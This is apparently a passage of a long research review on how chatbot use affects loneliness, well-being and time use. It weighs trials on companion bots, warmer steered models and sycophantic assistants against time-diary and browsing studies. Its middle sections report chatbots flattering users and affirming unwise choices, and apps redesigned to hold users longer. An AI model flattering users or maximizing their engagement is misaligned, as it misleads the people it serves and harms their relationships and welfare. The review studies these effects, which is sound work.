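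In all of these experiments, participants stopped using a product while nearly everyone around them kept using it. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects could differ if many users left at once. Someone who quits Facebook alone loses touch with friends who stay, but friends who left together might find another way to meet. Someone who stops using a chatbot can still get help from colleagues who have one, and those colleagues may have time to talk because they use it for part of their work. If nobody had a chatbot, more people would ask for help and fewer would have time to give it, so the effect on loneliness could be larger or smaller than in the trial.

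Competition creates a similar difference in valuations. One of the Korean participants used to think that using language models was cheating, but came to believe that anyone who didn't use them was the only one losing out. Part of the payment such a person demands for a month without AI is compensation for falling behind others, and they wouldn't demand that part if the others stopped too. Researchers could measure it by paying whole classes or offices to stop together, and comparing the payments their members demand with those demanded by people who stop alone.

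## Experiments that assign people to use AI or vary how it behaves

Experiments that pay people to stop using a product can study only those who already use it and are willing to give it up. Researchers can also ask randomly chosen people to use AI more, or give every participant an assistant and randomly vary how it behaves. Assigning use lets researchers study people whom deactivation experiments miss, including those who hardly use chatbots. But some of them would never have chosen to use AI this way, so the average effect may differ from the effect on someone like Maya, who talks to her chatbot at night because she wants to. Varying an assistant's behaviour shows how a particular design choice affects users, but not whether they would be better off without an assistant.

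### A personal conversation every day

In early 2026, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and left the other half to carry on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). At the end of the month, the group asked to use AI was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family, according to a news report on the trial (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026). Yet they described their AI conversations as pleasant, and rated them higher than the control group rated its own AI conversations.

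The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it doesn't give the result for WTA. In a trial this large, even effects too small to matter can be statistically significant. The economists' preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), put the smallest effect they could reliably detect at 0.06 SD with 8,000 people. With the larger sample, by this reference's calculation, a difference of about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 52nd, a smaller effect than that of leaving Facebook.

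The plan also included a direct test of whether valuations follow well-being. Before and after the 28 days, participants were to state how many euros they would accept to go without generative AI for a week. If the treated group's lives got worse, a rise in this amount would suggest that WTA was measuring something other than benefit, while a fall would suggest that participants had learned from experience. Fréget and colleagues expected that WTA could rise whether the conversations helped or harmed people, because those who were helped would want to keep them and those drawn into brooding over their problems might too. Researchers would therefore also need to measure well-being to tell whether a rise in WTA reflected a benefit.

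Two features of the question would make even a clear result harder to interpret. No money changed hands, so hypothetical bias could affect the answers. Also, according to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the question is about giving up AI for personal purposes, but the plan, which takes precedence, refers to giving up generative AI altogether. Under the plan's wording, someone who relies on a chatbot for work might ask for €50 regardless of how a month of personal conversations had affected her.

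It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. People in the treatment group both talked to an AI and dwelt on their feelings and worries every day, while the control group kept its usual habits, which for some people already included personal conversations with AI. A third group that wrote in a diary for ten minutes a day would have separated the two effects. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might in some cases prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance, leaving a person less inclined to call somebody or go out to dinner. Writing in a diary could also prolong rumination, but without replies that side with the user in a quarrel.

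### Evidence that AI use can help

Other experiments have found that talking to an AI relieves loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, studied AI companions, which are chatbots built to act as a friend or partner. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?*, participants talked for 15 minutes with one of several versions. A version instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it slightly. A version that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat reduced it the most, by about as much as talking to another person did. Loneliness also fell when people talked to an AI companion every day for a week.

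*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Sasin, 2025), a business school's account of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that participants underestimated this benefit. If so, a lonely person asked to value a companion before using it would name too low a price. Critics of these products worry about the opposite error, but both errors occur because people are poor at predicting how a product will affect them.

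The most favourable evidence comes from Mexico. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026), three economists tested Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. The chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a distressing thought or planning a mood-lifting activity. The economists recruited 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress through Facebook and Instagram ads. A randomly chosen half received free access for three or six months, and the rest had to wait until the study ended.

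Over six months, access to the app improved mental health by 0.29 SD, enough to move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. This effect is comparable to that of psychotherapy and nearly five times that of leaving Facebook. Severe symptoms became up to 27% less common. Women with access also slept better and missed less work, and by the economists' rough calculation, the reduction in absences alone was worth six times the cost of the app. They were also 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, so the app did not replace human care.

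The women made these gains with very little use of the app. In the first week 82% opened it, but only 36% were still active at two months and fewer than 10% at six. Use over the whole period averaged 242 minutes, a little over half the time Maya spends talking to her chatbot in bed in one week. The women who gained most were not the heaviest users. Angelucci and colleagues also randomised whether access lasted three months or six. The longer access raised use by 39% but produced no additional benefit, probably because the women had already learned the routines the app recommends for sleep, breathing and setting boundaries.

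This result is a problem for WTA as well as for engagement. By the sixth month, most of the treated women no longer opened the app. If asked then what they would accept to give it up for a month, most could reasonably have said they needed no payment, even though the app had improved their lives. In Becker and Murphy's terms, early use had built up a useful stock without creating a desire for more. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that a company that charges by subscription will collect only a fraction of the value of a product that works this quickly.

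The estimate may overstate the app's benefit. The women had responded to advertisements about emotional well-being, and those made to wait may have reported worse moods out of disappointment, while those with the app may have felt they ought to report progress. The better attendance at work suggests a real change, but the women reported that themselves too. An inactive app, or one with only the mood diary, would have been a stricter comparison.

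### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Assigned use | Comparison | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Consumers | 15 minutes with a companion | Weaker chatbots, a human partner | Straight after the conversation | Less lonely |
| UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) | First-year students | Daily texting with a supportive chatbot | Daily texting with another student | Over two weeks | No fall in loneliness |
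| Fréget and colleagues | French adults | Daily personal talk with any AI tool | Usual habits | After 28 days | Lonelier |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Distressed Mexican women | Access to a therapy app | Waiting for access | Over six months | Better mental health |

Timing may explain much of the disagreement between studies about loneliness. A person can feel less lonely for an hour after each conversation with an AI and still end the month lonelier if the conversations replace evenings with friends. Fréget and colleagues measured loneliness over a month, while De Freitas and colleagues measured it over an hour. De Freitas and colleagues also ran a one-week study, but a week may be too short for friendships to suffer.

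The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. The student trial in the table, led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, found that the chatbot eased negative mood but that only texting with a fellow student reduced loneliness. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but Li suggests that because it needed nothing in return, students never had the chance to look after someone else. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* points out that the human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly before texting, and that few of the students were severely lonely to begin with. A chatbot can be worse than a friend but still better than no company, and the trial doesn't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier.

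The Mexican trial differs from the others in purpose and population. The app's makers restrict the chatbot to mental health and have it direct users to exercises they can do without it. A general assistant discussing someone's worries follows no such plan unless the user asks for one. The Mexican women also had more room to improve than a cross-section of French adults, and most of them wanted help. Because the trials differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference explains their results. A researcher could find out by recruiting one group of distressed people and randomly offering each person the app, a general chatbot or a paper diary.

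For now, averaging the four results into an overall judgment of AI would be a mistake because they concern different products, even where the underlying language models are similar.

### Warmer and cooler versions of one model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying only one trait. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied relationship-seeking, a model's tendency to behave like a friend. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

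They controlled the trait inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces a reply. Kirk and colleagues trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes friendly replies more likely when it is added to the activations at one middle layer of a Llama model:

- New activations = original activations + *λ* × steering vector

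The multiplier *λ* sets how warm the model is. At +1 the model is very warm, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is formal and distant. Unlike written instructions, steering can't be undone by users asking the model to act differently. When the team simulated users who asked a model to act more like a tool or more like a close friend, models that followed written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models hardly changed.

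A total of 2,028 British adults enrolled in the spring of 2025 to talk to one of five versions of an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version they got, whether they discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model retained information from earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

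On the first day, participants rated the warm versions (those with *λ* above zero) about 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth conversation, this advantage had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cool ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cool versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both versions throughout the month.

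Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants said how sad they were that their conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week for all versions, somewhat faster for the warm ones, and was 6 points higher for the warm ones on average. People who had used the warm versions were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants' sense that the model understood them declined, and did so faster with the warm versions.

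None of this measurably affected their emotional or social health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The difference between the warm and cool versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These null results are far more informative than the one for mood in the two-week break from ChatGPT, because they rule out all but very small effects. The warm versions lifted people's mood during conversations a little more than the cool ones, but that advantage also shrank over the month.

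The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy. This fits the French trial and suggests that part of the harm in that trial may have come from talking about personal problems every day. Kirk and colleagues think the policy conversations helped people somewhat and the emotional ones had no effect, since only the policy group did better than a separate sample who had talked to the model once. However, people were not randomly assigned between those two samples, so this comparison is weaker.

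### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to seek it out. People usually want what they like, but with repetition they can keep wanting something they like less. This is most severe in drug addiction, where a person may crave a drug that no longer gives pleasure. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking models cause a mild version of this, because engagement ratings (liking) fell while separation distress and the desire for future companionship (wanting) grew.

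The distinction matters for every valuation in money. People asked how much they would accept to give up a chatbot have to imagine losing it, and they will ask for more money if the loss would make them sad. Their WTA could then rise from one month to the next while their enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues did not ask for such a price, so this remains a prediction, which the French economists set out to test.

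They also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% of people in the upper right cell came to want the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. That share is little evidence of dependency by itself, because individual trends over four weeks are quite noisy. If the two trends were unrelated and purely random, about a quarter of people would land in each cell.

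The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because noise should affect them equally. The dependency pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cool one, or one additional person for every 23. It was about 9 percentage points more common with a warm version and emotional topics than with a cool version and political topics, or one additional person for every 11.

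The other evidence that wanting grew is mixed. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid daily activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. As a behavioral measure, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study. Of these participants, 44% did, and the odds were twice as high as in the sample that had talked to it only once. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cool ones. Participants also couldn't show wanting in the most natural way, by choosing to come back more often, because the researchers fixed the schedule. The evidence that wanting grew is therefore weaker than the evidence that liking declined, which is well established in this trial.

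Engagement and attachment both peaked at a *λ* of 0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that they were becoming warmer. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a *λ* of about 0.28, which is below the peak, so developers who follow their users' ratings have a reason to make their models warmer.

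### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

People who choose to talk to a chatbot for longer also tend to be lonelier, but that doesn't show that the talking made them lonelier. The most cited evidence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

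The trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, saw other people less, and reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. Because participants chose their own time, the trial doesn't show that talking longer caused these differences.

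Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes one alternative explanation, but this adjustment can't account for loneliness that began during the month. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, she might grow lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had isolated her. Surveys that follow people over time have the same problem. The psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed 2,000 adults four times in a year and found a link between rising chatbot use and loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, estimates of this sort sometimes had the wrong sign.

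The trial had no group without a chatbot either. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both declines.

Even the comparison between voice and text, which were randomly assigned, is less secure than it appears. With minutes held constant, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But voice also made people talk longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore sets typical users of the engaging voice against unusually keen users of text. If keen users tend to be lonelier, adjusting for minutes will make voice look better than it is. Comparing the groups without the adjustment would avoid this.

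To learn whether heavy use does harm, a researcher would have to randomise how much people use AI, for example by setting different daily limits or paying some people for each minute they cut. The French trial comes close, since it randomly increased some people's personal use and loneliness rose with it. But it compared some assigned conversation with people's usual habits, so it cannot show how a second hour affects someone who has already talked for one.

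### Flattering assistants

Kirk's steering vector changed the model's sycophancy, its habit of agreeing with users or flattering them, as well as its friendliness. As *λ* rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Flattery may therefore explain some of the effects of warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied only flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, giving every version the same instructions about tone and style.

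The main trial had 1,364 American participants in four groups. In three of the groups, each participant had twelve conversations with a chatbot about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The chatbot affirmed the participant's views in one group, was neutral in another and challenged the participant's views in the third. The fourth group had no assigned chatbot. The researchers chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help a friend or going without sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

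Participants felt better after conversations with the flattering version, found it more helpful and felt more understood by it. At the end they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly makes friends look worse by comparison. In their data, the fall in satisfaction was associated with a narrowing gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by the humans in their lives.

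A user would hardly notice this harm, or would blame it on her friends. If Maya finds her flatmate less sympathetic than she used to, she has no reason to subtract anything from her $30. The effect is also modest, and flattery made no difference to general mood. The neutral version was more impartial than an ordinary chatbot, because language models tend to flatter by default and the researchers used a second step to remove approving phrases from each of its replies. The 0.20 SD is therefore the difference in effect between a flattering chatbot and an unusually impartial one, and switching from a typical chatbot to either would presumably matter less.

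### What early ratings predict

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single replies or short conversations. These early ratings might not predict how much people will like the product later, or how much good it will do.

The evidence is divided on whether users' liking lasts. A developer who compared Kirk's warm and cool versions on the first day would have overestimated the long-run advantage of warmth nearly threefold. The advantage would disappear after about six weeks of weekday conversations if it kept shrinking at the same rate, but the trial was too short to show whether it would. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering version kept its lead for three weeks and participants felt increasingly understood by it, whereas Kirk's participants felt less understood over time. Four conversations a week may be few enough for the novelty to last, or people may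 tire of flattery more slowly than of simulated friendship.

Opinions of a chatbot also shift with use alone. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Only some versions of the chatbot used personal information about the participant. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mostly from repeated contact and less from personalisation. A first-day rating therefore partly reflects that the product is new, with or without personalisation.

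Early ratings were worse at predicting benefit. French participants enjoyed the conversations that left them lonelier, and British participants preferred warm models, though these helped their health no more than cool ones did. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that participants preferred such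 models even when the advice was bad.

Asking users a better question, such as how helpful a model is, only sometimes leads developers to the right conclusion. It would have done so on the first day of Kirk's trial, where warm and cool models scored about the same on helpfulness and did about equally little for health. But participants in the flattery trial rated the flattering model as more helpful, so people can evidently mistake agreement for help. Their bids for differently tuned assistants have the same limitation.

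All of these trials concern personal conversation, where users can easily tell whether a reply is pleasant but not whether it is good. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband, for example, may need a year to find out, and by then nobody is asking her to rate the answer. Ratings may work much better for practical requests, which make up most chatbot use. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works, so her rating reflects the result.

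## Time-use diaries and browsing records

A chatbot that supplies a working spreadsheet formula mostly saves the user time, which economists can convert into money. They worked out how to do this for the early internet, on which people spent far more time than money, as they now do on chatbots. Economists measure the hours with diaries, in which people list what they did during a day, or with software that records which websites people visit.

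### Turning hours into money

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow set out the method in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). In 2004, internet access accounted for only about 0.2% of American consumer spending, but people spent around 10% of their leisure time online. Goolsbee and Klenow valued each hour online at the user's wage, because she could have used that hour for something else. By this measure, an hour online costs well-paid people more. If they spend much less of their free time online than other users do, demand is sensitive to price. Economists can estimate a demand curve by comparing users with different wages, even though nobody pays by the minute.

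Leaving out the access fee, the surplus follows from one of two formulas, depending on the assumed shape of the curve:

- Straight-line demand: surplus = *W* × *T* / (2*ε*)
- Constant elasticity: surplus as a share of full income = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(*σ* − 1)) − 1

Here *W* is the wage, *T* is the number of hours online, and *ε* is the percentage by which those hours fall when an hour becomes 1% more expensive. Full income is what a person would earn by working every available hour, and *s* is the share of it that she gives up by being online. The parameter *σ* measures how readily she would replace the internet with other things.

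If *s* is 5% and both elasticities are 1.5, the surplus is 1.7% of full income by the first formula and 10.8% by the second, which treats the first few minutes online as almost infinitely valuable. Brynjolfsson and Oh report in *The Attention Economy* that Goolsbee and Klenow's estimate was around 3% of income with a straight-line demand curve and up to 25% with the other curve. As with the cap in the chatbot survey, the estimate depends on a part of the curve where there are hardly any data.

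Brynjolfsson and Oh extended the method to free online services. They let the internet compete with television as well as with everything else, and gave the first minutes online a finite value. They estimated that American consumer surplus from free services grew by an average of $106 billion a year between 2007 and 2011. When they counted only the money people spent on internet access, the yearly gain from the whole internet was just $4.2 billion. Coyle and Nakamura (2021), in *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy*, give the general reason for counting time: when an extra minute of use costs no money, the relevant measure of what the user gives up is the time itself.

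The method assumes that an hour spent on something is worth at least as much as the best alternative use of that hour. Like other revealed-preference measures, it can fail when people give in to temptation. The wage can also misstate the value of the alternative. Nobody would pay Maya to work at midnight, so she gives up sleep, rather than wages, when she talks to her chatbot then.

She spent 561 minutes with the chatbot that week. At a wage of $15 an hour and an elasticity of 1.5, the straight-line formula gives a surplus of $47 a week, or about $200 a month, but she would accept $30 a month to give up chatbots. Three quarters of the $200 comes from the late nights that she wishes she had cut in half.

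### Why AI strains the method

Treating more time online as a sign of more benefit was reasonable for the early internet, because people went online largely to read, watch and talk. But many people use chatbots to finish tasks sooner. Suppose Maya has a task that takes 30 minutes by hand and comes up four times a week. A chatbot cuts it to 10 minutes, and a later model cuts it to 5. She also spends one evening a week with a companion app. The first half hour is worth $15 to her and the next 90 minutes are worth $3 in total, and her time is still worth $15 an hour. The makers then redesign the app so that it keeps her on it for a third hour, which is worth nothing to her.

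| Case | Time with AI per week | Surplus by the straight-line formula | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task takes 10 minutes | 40 minutes | $3.33 | $20 |
| Task takes 5 minutes | 20 minutes | $1.67 | $25 |
| Companion holds her for two hours | 2 hours | $10 | −$12 |
| Companion holds her for three hours | 3 hours | $15 | −$27 |

The formula ranks the four cases in the reverse of the correct order. Improving the model halves the measured surplus, while redesigning the companion raises it by 50%.

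Time spent can still rise with benefit if people do many more tasks when each one is quicker. If Maya did the 10-minute version more than twelve times a week, she would spend more time on it than she did by hand. But most people need only a limited number of tax answers or cover letters. Brynjolfsson and Oh's model can allow for a better internet delivering more per hour, but they had to measure quality separately, by counting active websites. For a chatbot, the equivalent measure would be the minutes it saves, which is what a researcher is trying to find.

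Another approach is to value the time that a product saves. Brynjolfsson and Oh cite Hal Varian's estimate that, by this measure, Google's search engine was worth up to $120 billion a year. The method works for Maya's task, but not for an hour of company, which she doesn't want to get through faster. A researcher therefore needs to know whether each activity is a chore or a pleasure before deciding how to value the time spent on it.

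### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) makes this distinction for the websites that Americans visit at home. It uses records from Comscore, which tracks browsing on the computers of consenting households. The data cover over 200,000 households from 2021 to 2024, of which 42,886 had long enough records for the main estimates. A language model sorted 160,000 websites into productive sites (such as search engines, shops and homework sites), leisure sites (such as Facebook and Twitch) and sites with mixed uses.

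Households that adopt ChatGPT differ from those that don't, and something like a lost job could lead a person both to try a chatbot and to browse differently. Blank and colleagues therefore used differences between households that predate ChatGPT. They measured each household's "exposure", the share of its 2021 browsing that was on sites whose main activities a chatbot could largely take over, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet. They then compared households that differed in exposure but were similar in age, income, city and broad interests.

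Households with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, their total browsing rose by about 3% more than other households' and their leisure browsing about 4% more, with no difference in productive browsing. If ChatGPT caused all of this, the few extra adopters must account for the whole change. Dividing the browsing effects by the adoption effect then implies that adopting ChatGPT multiplies a household's leisure browsing by about 4.5 and its total browsing by about 3.5.

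These multiples are hard to believe for a product that took up 0.4% of browsing time at the end of 2024. They are also imprecise. The published standard errors imply a plausible range of 1.1 to about 19 times for leisure browsing. The estimate is probably biased upward too, because a household that used ChatGPT only on a phone counts as a non-adopter. If the data missed half of the extra adoption because it was on phones, the estimate of 4.5 would fall to about 2.1.

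Exposure could also be related to leisure for reasons that don't involve ChatGPT. A household that spent much of 2021 on homework sites probably had a student in it, who may play more games after finishing school, with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, and the extra leisure appeared mainly in 2024, when adoption grew fastest. Both findings support their interpretation, although a year is a short time to detect a slow change.

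### The implied efficiency gain

Browsing records show how long a household spent on its tasks but not how much it got done, so Blank and colleagues used a model to infer efficiency. They first measured how people divide extra time online, using rainy weather, which keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. Productive browsing should therefore grow about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. Given the rise in leisure after ChatGPT, it should have grown a great deal, but it hardly changed. The model attributes the missing growth to efficiency, on the assumption that households were getting the same things done in less time:

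- (1 − *η*) × ln(1 + *δ*) = 0.68 × 1.51 − 0.01 ≈ 1.01

The right-hand side is the expected growth in productive browsing minus the actual growth, both in logarithms. On the left, *δ* is the efficiency gain, and *η* measures how readily a household takes on more productive tasks when they get easier. Blank and colleagues convert 1.01 into a gain of 176%. If leisure activities also became more efficient, by up to half as much, the figure falls to 76%. They conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks online. Trials at work found smaller gains, of 25% to 56%.

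However, the 76% to 176% figure is still scaled by the factor 1 − *η*. In the middle of the range that Blank and colleagues consider, *η* is about 0.84. At that value, by this reference's calculation, removing the scaling makes households between 32 and about 520 times as efficient. A half-hour task would then take roughly four seconds to a minute. That may be true of looking up a fact, but not of everything productive that people do online.

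The most likely explanation is that the estimated rise in leisure is far too large. If leisure browsing rose by only 11%, the bottom of its plausible range, the same formula gives an actual efficiency gain of about 45%, which is similar to the results of the workplace trials. The study is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT speeds up household tasks than of how large the speedup is.

People's browsing just before and after they opened ChatGPT gives more direct evidence. In half-hour windows around its use, people spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites and 8% on leisure. The productive share was 25 percentage points higher than among similar people who never used ChatGPT. Households evidently used it more for chores and study than for fun.

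### Does more online leisure mean higher welfare?

Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made households better off by freeing time for leisure. But leisure browsing rose without any fall in productive browsing, so the extra hours must have come from something the records leave out. The most harmless possibility is that people watched videos on a laptop instead of a phone, which would add no leisure. The hours could also have come from offline chores, which would be a benefit, or from sleep and evenings with friends. Losing time with friends is plausible, because Zhao and colleagues' American participants spent more time socialising when they gave up AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Blank and colleagues themselves discourage conclusions about how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

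Even if ChatGPT did free the time, the value of that time depends on how people used it. Games' share of adopters' browsing rose by about 10 percentage points, the clearest increase of any category. Judged by people's choices, an hour of games is worth at least as much as what it replaced. But leisure browsing also includes Facebook and Instagram, and Allcott and colleagues found in their phone experiment that people spent more time on these than they wanted to. If a chatbot saves someone an hour and they spend it on a tempting app, the net benefit may be small.

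Browsing classed as productive has a similar problem. The sites most over-represented around ChatGPT sessions include several coursework sites and Quillbot, which rewrites text. In such records, Maya's chatbot-written coursework would look like an efficient evening of study.

### Longer working days

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that people in jobs exposed to AI worked more and had less leisure. The study used the American Time Use Survey, in which a government interviewer takes each respondent through the previous day in 15-minute steps. Because the diary covers 24 hours, it includes the offline activities that browsing records miss.

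The economists compared diaries from 2022 with diaries from 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a chatbot could help with. Compared with a worker at the 25th percentile of this ranking, one at the 75th gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure. In a longer comparison from 2004 to 2023, based on patents for all kinds of AI, the difference in working time was 2.25 hours, or 1.15 when they looked only at changes within occupations. The lost leisure was mainly relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time stayed about the same.

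Jiang and colleagues suggest three reasons. AI can make an hour of work more productive, so workers and employers have a reason to add hours. It can help employers monitor their staff. And where workers have little bargaining power, firms or customers receive most of the gains, so workers don't become rich enough to choose more free time. The effect was larger where workers had fewer alternative employers. Whether workers benefit depends on the reason. A freelancer who works longer because each hour now earns more has benefited, judged by her own choice, while a clerk whose employer has raised her targets may be worse off.

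The effect of ChatGPT is uncertain because the diaries don't record who used it. Even if the share of workers using it were 25 percentage points higher in the highly exposed jobs than in the others, a generous assumption for 2023, each extra user would have had to work 15 more hours a week to produce the average difference. Office work was also changing for other reasons, including the end of many pandemic arrangements. The longer comparison is less vulnerable to one unusual year, but most of it covers technology that predates chatbots.

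The two studies are compatible, because people who finish a chore early at home keep the time they save, whereas at work an employer can fill it with another task. The same person could work longer, see friends less and spend more of the evening on her laptop. Neither study can measure these changes together, because the browsing records leave out what people do offline and the time-use diaries don't record AI use.

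In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed workers in South Korea. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change, a few reported reductions of over 20%, and a small group said that AI had made their work take longer.

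### Diaries that record feelings

An ordinary time-use diary counts an hour of dinner with friends and an hour of dinner alone as the same amount of eating. In 2004 Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues published the day reconstruction method, which also records feelings. Participants divide the previous day into episodes. For each one, they note when it began and ended, what they were doing and who was with them, and rate how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness, frustration and worry. Recalling the day in order helps them remember how they felt in each episode, so that they don't just give their general opinion of commuting or childcare.

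Kahneman and Krueger later proposed summarizing such diaries with the U-index, the share of waking time people spend in unpleasant episodes. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest emotion was negative. Calculating the index doesn't require wage data or questions about hypothetical sums of money. The index is also less affected by differences in how people use rating scales, because someone who never gives top marks can still say whether she was more frustrated than happy.

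Suppose that Maya is awake for 960 minutes on a day without a chatbot and finds 180 of them unpleasant (120 on coursework and 60 on a crowded train). Her U-index is 19%. A chatbot that cuts the coursework to 40 minutes lowers the index to 10% if she spends the other 80 minutes on something pleasant. But suppose she also stays up an extra hour to talk to it, enjoys the conversation, and is irritable for 150 minutes the next day. Counting those minutes, her index over the longer day is 25%. Because she enjoyed the whole conversation, her ratings of the chatbot alone would not reflect the harm.

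No prominent AI study seems to have used the full method. The earlier experiments mostly measured mood with periodic questionnaires or ratings straight after a conversation. Suh and Oh come closest, combining the time workers save with workers' reports of how fulfilling their tasks are. The American Time Use Survey has occasionally included questions about how people felt during a few of the day's activities, including in 2021, but that was before ChatGPT.

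A study of this kind could recruit several thousand chatbot users and randomly assign some to stop using the chatbot for a while or to use a different version. On a few randomly chosen mornings, each participant would reconstruct the previous day and mark every episode that involved AI. With permission, the researchers could check these episodes against chat logs, since people may forget a question that took only a minute. They would compare the groups' U-indexes over whole days and continue the diary after the treatment ended to include tasks that people had put off. The sample would have to be large because days vary so much.

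The index gives mild boredom the same weight as misery, and it counts flattery as time well spent. Maya's frustrating but useful tutoring session would count against the product, so a researcher would need to measure skills separately.

### Reported and measured time savings

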